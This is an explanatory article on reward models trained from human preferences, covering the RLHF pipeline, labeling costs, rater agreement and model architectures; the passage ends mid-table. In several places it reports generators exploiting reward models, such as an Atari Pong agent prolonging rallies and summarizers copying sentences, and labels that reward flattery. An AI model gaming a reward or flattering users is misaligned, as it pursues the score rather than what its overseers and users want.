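# Reward models trained on human preferences: what they cost to build, how they fail, and when generative models can do without them

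## What a reward model does and why some want to drop it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated picture, and returns a single number estimating how much people would like that output. Developers train the network on human comparisons ("of these two answers, this one is better") and then use its scores to train a second network, the generator, which writes the text or makes the pictures. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became famous with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one component of "post-training", the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text from the internet.

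### Comparisons in place of a formula

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network by trial and error so that it collects more of some reward. The reward is easy to define in a video game, which keeps score, but most things people want have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what function of camera pixels amounts to "clean". An engineer could choose a simpler reward, such as one for a low count of visible crumbs, but the robot could then earn a high reward by pushing the crumbs under a plate.

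Text has the same problem, and it has been measured there. Researchers have often graded machine-written summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with the choices of hired labelers. On pairs of summaries from models that had learned only by imitation, ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time. On pairs from a better model, trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. A reward model trained on human comparisons agreed with the labelers on a modest 62% of those pairs.

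The gap between recognizing a flaw and defining it is probably even wider for images. People can easily see that a drawn hand has an extra finger, but no one has a simple formula over pixel values that identifies such hands.

People can reliably compare two outputs. Christiano's team found that raters were much more consistent when choosing between two video clips than when giving one clip an absolute score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found the same with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that choosing the better of two answers often takes far less effort than writing an ideal one.

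A model of the comparisons is needed because paying people to judge all the generator's outputs as it produces them would cost too much. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their system's behavior and used a learned reward function for the rest.

### The pipeline, step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3, which could continue text but had no particular tendency to do what a user asked.

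**Supervised fine-tuning.** The generator learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. This step teaches the question-and-answer format and gives the later steps a sensible starting point.

**Preference pairs.** The fine-tuned generator then produced several answers to each prompt, and labelers ranked them. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this step. Labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

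**The reward model.** To turn pairs into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two outputs $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the chance that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Chess's Elo system uses the same idea to turn the gap between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other.

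Training then looks for scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeler preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and the training algorithm changes the network's weights to bring down the average of this over all pairs.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model's predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the two scores is about 2.7 times as large. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore move them most, which is useful when the labels are right but a problem when they are wrong.

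Only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a score means nothing on its own. Developers usually shift the whole scale to a convenient zero; Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The loss only compares outputs for the same prompt, so the shift can differ from prompt to prompt, and a poem that scores 2 isn't necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 1.

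The other is that Bradley–Terry is a fairly crude assumption about people. It gives each output a single number, so it cannot represent a group of labelers who on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that people almost never pick the worse option when the gap in scores is huge, whereas real raters sometimes slip even when the choice is easy. Christiano's team patched this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses Bradley–Terry for most of its analysis but calls it unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters, as they are in any large project.

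**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.** In the last step, the generator answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang's team used 31,000 prompts without human labels. Their algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the generator can change in a single update. Reinforcement learning is used because text consists of discrete words, so gradients can't pass from the score back through the choice of each word, and ordinary gradient training does not apply directly.

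Left to itself, this step goes wrong. The reward model has only seen outputs of a certain kind, and its scores are trustworthy only for outputs like those. The objective therefore includes a charge for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning), and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator made just after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the generator is penalized for diverging from the reference model.

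In practice, one subtracts $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ from the score of each output. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer loses 0.23 points if the generator makes it ten times as likely as the reference model does, and 0.69 points if it makes it a thousand times as likely. The generator can still make an answer much more likely, but only if the gain in score outweighs the penalty.

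Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the generator in the region where the reward model is valid and to preserve some variety in the outputs. In their style experiments, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked labelers to judge only style.

Developers can repeat the last three steps, using new comparisons of the improved generator's outputs. Bai, Jones and colleagues did this about once a week at the AI company Anthropic (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

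### Where it came from

Learning from human ratings predates 2017, but that year's paper by Christiano's team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, is the usual starting point for the modern version. Their systems played Atari games and moved simulated robots, and raters compared clips one or two seconds long. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behavior nobody had a reward function for. In an early sign of how the method can fail, when the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

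Ziegler's team applied the method to pretrained language models two years later and added the KL penalty. For changing the style of a text, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had mostly become what the researchers called "smart copiers" that took whole sentences from the article. Labelers liked these summaries, possibly because copied sentences were quick to check for accuracy. The reward model learned this preference, though it wasn't quite what the researchers wanted.

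Stiennon and colleagues did better on summaries by training and supervising their labelers much more closely. InstructGPT then extended the approach from single tasks to whatever users asked. In its best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed later in 2022, using the same methods with small changes to the data collection.

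### The dispute, and what "no reward model" means

Some researchers want to drop the reward model because it complicates training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure", since it involves training several models and sampling from one of them throughout. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) objects that a good reward model for image generators requires a large dataset, a well-chosen architecture and a lot of manual tuning. Even then, the reward model is imperfect, and the generator can learn to exploit its mistakes.

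The summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the reinforcement learning for their larger model used about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). The labeling produced comparisons, and a method that trains the generator directly on comparisons needs them just as much. Such a method could save only the processor time and the engineering that goes with it.

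Defenders say that a reward model gets more out of the same labels. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey of image generators, grants that dropping the reward model removes the risk of a badly specified one, but notes that a reward model can score outputs for new prompts and be reused in later rounds of training. Swamy and colleagues report that the two-stage route often gives better generators in practice. They find this odd, and it is, because a reward model trained on a set of pairs can contain no information about preferences beyond what is in the pairs. Lambert likewise writes that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out" over simpler ones, but this observation covers more than reward models, since some of the most successful reinforcement learning now uses no model of human preferences.

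This last point shows how slippery the phrase "no reward model" is. People use it for at least three different arrangements.

One way to drop the reward model is to train the generator directly on the preference pairs. The best-known method of this type is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues. It keeps the human comparisons and the Bradley–Terry assumption but removes the separate scoring network and the reinforcement learning. It still has an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely an output is under the trained generator than under the reference model.

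Another option is to use an existing language model as the judge. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) lists such judges as a flexible alternative, though it still describes reward models as central to aligning language models. The developer doesn't have to train a scorer and may not need new human labels. But the judge is itself a scorer, and the generator is usually still trained to score well with it, so exploitation remains a concern.

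Another option is to check answers by rule. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the typical case, in which a program tests whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution and is in the required format. This removes the need for learned preferences, but it requires an answer that a program can recognize as correct. That is not feasible for tasks like writing a wedding toast, and it can be hard even in mathematics, where a proof may take many valid forms.

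A single system can use several of these. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly with rule-based rewards on reasoning problems. According to Lambert, it added reward models for general preferences in the final stage.

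## Collecting the preference data, and what it costs

Training a reward model requires people to compare many outputs, and someone has to organize and pay them. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the book on RLHF, Lambert calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no developer had released an open model along with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders depend on a few papers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia, 2025) is one of the most detailed, and describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons.

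### Prompts and outputs

The prompts should resemble what users will ask, which is hard to arrange before a product has users. Few of OpenAI's customers sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers had to write the first prompts for InstructGPT themselves. Once an early version was running, Ouyang and colleagues could use the prompts people typed into it. They removed near-duplicates, capped each user at 200 prompts, and never split one user's prompts between the training and test data. Almost 46% of the resulting prompts asked for a piece of writing and only 3.5% for a classification, a task that is common in academic datasets because it is easy to grade.

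Wang's team took its prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and sampled them by language, topic and complexity. It left out unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so a developer who used only this dataset would have no direct evidence of how people want a chatbot to handle them.

Each prompt then needs at least two answers. Most of the answers for InstructGPT came from the generator OpenAI was training. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the two answers to each prompt came from different models in a pool of 17. Answers from different models are probably easier for raters to tell apart, but some of the differences will be in style. Wang and colleagues criticize a popular test of reward models for this, and the criticism presumably applies to training pairs too.

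### Instructions, raters and the interface

Raters need to know what "better" means, and Wang's guidelines for them ran to several pages. Raters first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explained the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. They then compared the two answers. They could use a search engine but not a chatbot.

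The instructions given to raters affect what the reward model learns. Wang's team told raters of computer code to consider its comments and style as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on these code pairs did worse at recognizing correct code than one trained only on science and mathematics questions (65.5% against 68.5% on one benchmark, 54.8% against 66.7% on another). The team suggests that the style instructions were responsible, since the benchmarks count only correctness. For InstructGPT, Ouyang's team told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned different priorities from those used to judge the result.

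The choice of raters also matters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose by testing how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Wang's project used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, recruited through the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Its science raters needed a relevant degree, and its code raters needed experience as software engineers. Over half the raters of general questions were in the United States. The largest groups of code raters were in the United States, India and Egypt.

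Some developers collect judgments from users instead. Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows several interfaces for this: ChatGPT has sometimes given users two answers side by side, the public site Arena lets visitors declare a tie, and image generators often offer several pictures to choose from. A thumbs-up button is simpler, but it rates only one answer, so it doesn't produce a preference pair.

### Pairs, rankings and grades

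Paid raters can compare two answers or put a longer list in order. A ranking of $K$ outputs yields

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, because each output can be matched with $K-1$ others and this counts every pair twice. Hence InstructGPT's 6 pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. The saving in effort is large: a labeler who ranks nine answers reads nine texts, while 36 separate comparisons would involve reading 72. At four to nine answers per prompt, OpenAI's 33,000 prompts work out at somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

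Those 36 pairs hold at most about half as much information as 36 independent comparisons, though, because about 18.5 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of the 362,880 ways to order nine answers. When Ouyang's team shuffled all the pairs together, the overlap between them also made the reward model overfit (learn quirks of the training data) after a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this and was faster, because the network had to run on each answer only once.

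Raters can also say how much better one answer is. Wang's raters chose among six levels, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", or declared neither answer valid. Anthropic's early interface had eight levels. An even number of levels prevents a rater from choosing a tie, but averaging several raters can still produce one, and Wang's team left tied pairs out of reward model training. The standard Bradley–Terry loss uses only which answer won. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' training data, reports that for its Llama 2 chatbot, Meta recorded four degrees of preference and added a margin to the loss, so that a stronger preference called for a wider gap in scores.

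### How often raters agree

The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Stiennon and colleagues measured 72% agreement on summaries. Expertise didn't eliminate disagreement. The researchers on that project agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest, though they reached 95% when they discussed the comparisons first.

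In a simple model of rater agreement, every pair has a better answer and each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Agreement of 72% implies that $p$ is about 0.83, so roughly one label in six is wrong. A majority vote of three raters would be wrong about one time in thirteen, and it would agree with another equally reliable rater 78% of the time. Stiennon's team found a similar improvement when it took the most common of three labels, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. In reality, mistakes cluster on the hard pairs, where extra votes help less.

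Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more heavily than small ones. This figure isn't comparable with the 72% because the team filtered the ratings in a way that guarantees some of the agreement. They collected three to five ratings for each pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even these differed by more than two points.

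### How disagreement and bias enter the labels

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness, which more votes will help with, and some comes from real differences in taste. Filters like Wang's don't distinguish between the two, so they remove contested questions along with sloppy ratings, and the reward model learns little about those questions.

Keeping the conflicting labels has its own drawback. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that when they mixed pairs expressing opposite preferences in early experiments, the reward models tended to rely on superficial cues such as text format. They did not study this in depth, but it makes sense. If the labels cancel out on substance, the model will rely mainly on whatever still predicts them, which may be formatting such as bullet points.

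To test how much it matters whose preferences the labels record, Ouyang's team divided its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and the fifth group's choices with 69.6%. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other labelers too, at least among contractors hired by the same company and given the same instructions.

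A majority vote won't correct a bias that all three raters share. Lambert lists several such biases, including preferences for long answers, for certain formatting and for answers that begin well. Raters probably favor long answers because they can see at a glance that an answer is thorough, while checking that it is right takes work. The labelers who rewarded copied sentences in early summarization experiments may also have been saving effort.

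Wang's team has good evidence that the preference data affect a reward model's bias toward wordy answers. The team trained two reward models from the same starting network, one on the English pairs and one on pairs in 13 other languages. When a correct answer and an incorrect one were both concise, each model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was wordy, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%. Headings, bold type and lists also influenced the English model somewhat more than the multilingual one.

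It is hard to say which difference between the two datasets caused this. Different vendors supplied them, and Scale AI's English-language raters gave stronger verdicts than Translated's multilingual raters. The multilingual prompts were also older and perhaps easier.

Flattery is harder to detect. A person whose question contains an opinion may prefer the answer that agrees with it, and few instruction documents will cover this. One remedy would be to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers, an idea Lambert credits to a question from the researcher John Schulman. But this makes long conversations impractical, because the author would have to wait for the judge to choose an answer before replying to it.

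Position bias, by contrast, is easy to check. If raters don't favor the answer on one side and the order is random, the average verdict should be near zero. In Wang's data it was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

### What a label costs

Most large developers buy labels from vendors. A typical contract might cost about $500,000, which Lambert considers small, and run for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. In Lambert's account, teams spend most of the early weeks working out what the instructions should have been, and often discard much of the data they receive. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. Deliveries continue even if the developer's training system isn't ready.

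Workers are also in short supply. Vendors favor large or famous customers, and developers have to book mathematics and coding raters weeks ahead. According to Lambert, some customers got the data they had paid for only after threatening legal or financial action. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of data probably never goes into a final model.

Prices per label are harder to find. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites $0.67 for one human preference label, the price another research team paid Google Cloud's annotation service. Liu and colleagues estimate that their labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Their annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair, and some of the researchers labeled without pay.

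These prices seem too low for expert work. At five minutes per label, $0.67 comes to about $8 an hour, before the vendor takes its share. Wang's raters, who had to write a paragraph or more about every answer, must have needed more than five minutes.

At the other extreme, Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 for each expert-made item of training data. This figure covers all kinds of human data, including problems with checkable answers. They also estimate that the industry spent 3.1 times as much on data labeling in 2024 as on computing for that year's leading models. That ratio is probably too high as a guide to any one model, because it compares the entire revenue of labeling companies with the cost of only the final training runs of a few well-known models.

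Raghavendra's team paid about $0.0011 for each preference label from OpenAI's GPT-4o, roughly one six-hundredth of the price of a human label. The low price of model labels helps explain why many newcomers skip human data.

### Why labels go stale

Preference labels can become less useful as the generator improves, even though they remain accurate. Suppose an early generator often makes arithmetic errors. Raters will mostly prefer the answers with correct arithmetic, and the reward model will learn to favor them. After some training, nearly all the generator's arithmetic is correct, and its answers differ mainly in tone or in how well they explain the working. The old labels contain little information about either, so a reward model trained on them will score these differences unreliably, and the generator will be trained on those scores. The Pong agent that learned only to keep the rally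 going had the same problem, because all its comparisons were collected at the start of training.

The usual remedy is on-policy data, meaning comparisons of outputs from the current generator or a close predecessor. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes over a million such comparisons, which the company bought in 14 weekly batches while the generator was improving.

As the answers got better, raters found it harder to choose. The share of pairs they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share with a strong preference fell. New labels therefore tend to cost the same but provide less information. Under the simple model of agreement above, a researcher on Stiennon's project would have been wrong about 11% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 23% on the hardest, which compared two outputs of a generator already trained by reinforcement learning.

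Lambert considers on-policy data important but says that the need for it is not well documented, and Wang's results suggest that the data need not match the generator exactly. The 17 models in Wang's project did not include Llama 3.3, yet reinforcement learning against the English reward model raised Llama 3.3's score on the Arena Hard benchmark from 62.4 to 87.0. Varied outputs from models of roughly the same generation were evidently close enough. A developer starting from a good public model may not need fresh labels at first, but one who keeps improving a generator for months probably will.

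### Making human labels go further

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI gathered 40 million already labeled preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs had prompts or answers written by language models, and many of the labels were unreliable. The team spent its human effort working out which pairs to trust.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, people labeled some pairs carefully, with notes on what a good answer should contain, and used search engines and chatbots to check facts and code. The team trained a reward model, found the human-labeled pairs that it ranked incorrectly or with low confidence, and took similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models then labeled these new pairs, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs as examples.

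The second stage used no new human labels. If a pair's existing label matched the prediction of the best reward model so far, the pair could stay unchanged. Otherwise, the team used language models to decide. As a further check, they used a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. About 26 million pairs remained, of which people had fully verified fewer than 500,000, or under 2%.

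The team tested the effect of curation on an earlier version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set barely improved the reward model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion, on the average of six benchmarks.

The researchers also took the first round apart to see which steps mattered. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering improved it by 2.3. In a separate test, the gain depended heavily on what the annotators had to work with:

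| What the human annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---:|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, chatbots and the full checking procedure | 3.2 points |

So a cheap human label made from a quick read may be poor value. The results are also in tension with Wang's ban on chatbots. Wang's team wanted to be sure that the preferences were human, while Liu's wanted them to be correct. The second aim seems more sensible for questions of fact, but that is less clear for questions of taste. Liu's team gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs, discarded those that annotators couldn't decide, and concedes that its procedure may miss minority preferences. Its success is therefore better evidence about checkable answers than about matters of taste, such as poems.

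### Demonstrations or comparisons

Developers have to split their data budget between comparisons and demonstrations, which are example answers that people write for supervised fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues studied how to divide it in more than 1,000 training runs on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. They used models of up to 8 billion parameters and between 100 and 20,000 training examples. They mostly used DPO to train on the comparisons.

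With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, the best mix shifted toward comparisons, often about three for every demonstration. The mix could matter more than the amount of data. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations.

Dropping demonstrations entirely was a mistake, especially in mathematics. A model that had never seen the required step-by-step format didn't learn it reliably from 10,000 comparisons. Spending even a tenth of the budget on demonstrations raised results on analytical benchmarks by 15–20%. This is plausible, because a comparison only marks which of two answers is better, so if neither has the right format, the model gets no example of it.

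The best split also depends on prices. The paper cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration, close to the $0.67 for a comparison. Spending most of a large budget on demonstrations was best only when they were much cheaper than comparisons. But an expert's essay surely costs more than an expert's choice between two essays, which strengthens the case for comparisons. The experiments all used small models and fixed sets of pairs, so the three-to-one ratio is only a starting point for a larger project.

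### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants three raters to judge each of 50,000 pairs, and later repeats the whole collection with outputs from the improved generator. Each round takes 150,000 judgments. The table uses the low end of Liu's estimate and the price that Raghavendra's team cites.

| | At $0.10 per judgment | At $0.67 per judgment |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 50,000 pairs | $15,000 | $100,500 |
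| One full refresh | $15,000 | $100,500 |
| **Total** | **$30,000** | **$201,000** |

These totals cover labels only. If a fifth of the pairs is unusable, the developer must buy 62,500 in each round to get 50,000, which raises the higher total to about $251,000. One demonstration for every three of the original pairs would add nearly 17,000 demonstrations and cost roughly $8,000 to $17,000 on the cited estimate. If experts made the 300,000 judgments at Zhu and Kang's assumed $100 per item, the labels would cost $30 million.

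Labeling also takes time. Liu's team had fewer than 20 annotators and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, the 300,000 judgments would take about two to three years, and the generator would have changed again by then. A vendor with thousands of raters can do the work in weeks, and that speed is a large part of what its customers pay for.

Under the simple model of agreement, three pairs rated once each carry about one and a half times as much information as one pair rated three times. If prompts and outputs are cheap, a developer may do better to collect more training pairs with one rater each and use three raters per pair only for the test set, where a wrong label distorts every later decision.

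Mixing human and AI labels would buy more preference pairs for the same money. Liu and colleagues sketch a $50,000 plan with assumed prices of $0.50 for a human-verified pair, $0.05 for one labeled by a language model with human examples, and $0.01 for one that passes through the automatic stage. The plan exceeds its budget, because its 50,000 human-verified pairs and 500,000 pairs at $0.05 would use up the $50,000, leaving nothing for the several million automatic pairs it also lists. Cutting the $0.05 pairs to 300,000 would leave enough for a million automatic ones.

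### What direct methods still pay for

The budget table above would look the same for a direct preference method such as DPO, which has almost all of the same costs. The pairs will also reflect the raters' preference for long or flattering answers, whichever network is trained on them.

The saving is in computing, which can cost little compared with labels. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples cost Raghavendra's team about $1.75, or less than 0.02 cents per example. Reinforcement learning costs more, but even the 320 GPU-days that Stiennon's team needed for its larger model would cost only about $13,000 at the same hourly rate, which is less than one round of labels at the lowest price in the table. Very large generators need far more computing, so the comparison may be different for them.

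As a generator changes, a reward model can score its new outputs as long as the model's judgments remain accurate, so a developer can put off the next round of human labels. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has no way to judge new outputs, so its user has to buy new comparisons or find another source of labels.

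## Choosing the architecture and size

A reward model is nearly always an existing language model with a small change to its final layer. Fifty thousand comparisons can teach a network which of two explanations people prefer, but not what the explanations mean, and a language model already has much of that knowledge.

### From language model to reward model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer in turn updates these numbers. A large matrix then converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to predict the next token.

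To make a reward model, developers remove this matrix and attach a linear layer, or scalar head, that computes a single number:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_{\text{last}} + b.$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the output, $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length as $h_{\text{last}}$, and $b$ is a constant that shifts the scores. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole answer. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the head has about 4,000 weights and replaces a matrix of more than 500 million. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss usually adjusts the rest of the network too.

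Reward models usually start from the generator after supervised fine-tuning, according to *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), but other checkpoints can work equally well. For InstructGPT, OpenAI started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, and got similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or the fine-tuned generator.

The model family can matter much more. Liu and colleagues at Skywork trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same 26 million pairs. The one that started from Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, which mostly measure how often a reward model picks the better answer, while the one that started from Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 79.3.

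Scalar reward models take little compute to run. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), they need only one forward pass (one run through the network) to score a complete output. A generator needs a pass for every token it writes.

### Alternatives to a single score

| Type | Input | Output | Computing needed | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
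| Scalar | One output | One score | One pass | Reinforcement learning, best-of-N |
| Pairwise | Two outputs | Chance that A is better | One longer pass, often repeated with the order swapped | Labeling pairs, ranking a few candidates |
| Multi-score | One output | A score for each quality | One pass, or one per model | Goals that conflict, such as helpfulness and safety |
| Ensemble | One output | An average score and a measure of disagreement | One pass per member | Cases where a confident mistake is costly |
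| Step-level | One worked solution | A score for each step | One pass or many | Mathematics and other long reasoning |
| Generative | One or more outputs | A written judgment, then a verdict or score | One pass per written token | Answers that take work to check |

All of these also take the prompt as input.

A pairwise model can compare two answers directly, which helps when they give different dates for the same event, for example. It also doesn't assume that each output has a fixed score, so it can represent the circular preferences that Bradley–Terry rules out. But the measured benefit is small. Mahan's team trained a pairwise model and a Bradley–Terry model on the same 61,000 pairs, both starting from Llama 3.1 8B, and each predicted about 73–74% of held-out preferences. The number of comparisons also rises quickly with the number of candidates. Scoring 16 outputs takes 16 scalar scores,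 but comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, or 240 if the developer checks both orders, although a tournament needs fewer.

Multi-score models are useful when one number would hide a conflict, such as when a detailed answer to a dangerous request is very helpful but very unsafe. For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for answers with a low safety score, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A single network with several heads takes less compute to run, but raters have to grade every quality. Separate scores let developers change the weight on safety without retraining the reward model, but they don't obviously improve accuracy. ArmoRM, an open multi-score model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 67.4 on the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, while a scalar model of the same size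 with different training data averaged 69.1.

An ensemble is a group of reward models that developers train separately, for instance on different random samples of the pairs. The more the models' scores for an output differ, the less trustworthy their average is. Christiano's team used an ensemble in 2017, partly to choose which clips to send to raters, though choosing clips this way hurt performance on some tasks. Ensembles don't help with errors that all the models share, such as a bias toward long answers learned from the same raters.

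Step-level scorers, or process reward models, score each step of a solution, which shows where it went wrong. A scalar model gives the whole solution a single score. Training a step-level scorer requires a label for each step. An expert can check the steps, or a generator can finish the solution several times from each one while a program counts how often it reaches the right answer. At eight attempts per step, labeling a ten-step solution takes 80 attempts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, finds that building this data is often a major part of the cost. Scoring can also take a lot of compute, because some designs need several passes or a search through possible continuations.

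### Reward models that write a judgment

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to produce text. It usually takes two answers and names the better one. Unlike an off-the-shelf chatbot used as a judge, it has been trained on preference pairs.

Mahan and colleagues tested two versions. One produces a single token naming the winner, and the probability of that token serves as the model's confidence. The other writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and the share of votes over several attempts can serve as the probability. Either kind can provide a reward for reinforcement learning. If $p$ is the probability that an output beats a fixed reference answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives

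$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Preference data rarely include a written judgment for a model to imitate. Mahan's team had the model write its own judgments and checked their verdicts against the labels. The team then used DPO to make judgments with correct verdicts more likely and those with incorrect verdicts less likely. Training the model only to imitate the judgments with correct verdicts barely improved it.

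Later projects mostly use reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give either a one-token verdict or a reasoned one. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared scalar and generative models trained on the same data. The table shows how much written reasoning helped. In the column without reasoning, the results for Mahan and Wu come from one-token verdicts, and those for Lee come from scalar models.

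| Study and model size | Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mahan and colleagues, 8B | Pairs like the training data | about 73–74% | 73.9% |
| Mahan and colleagues, 8B | RewardBench | 78.9% | 81.9% |
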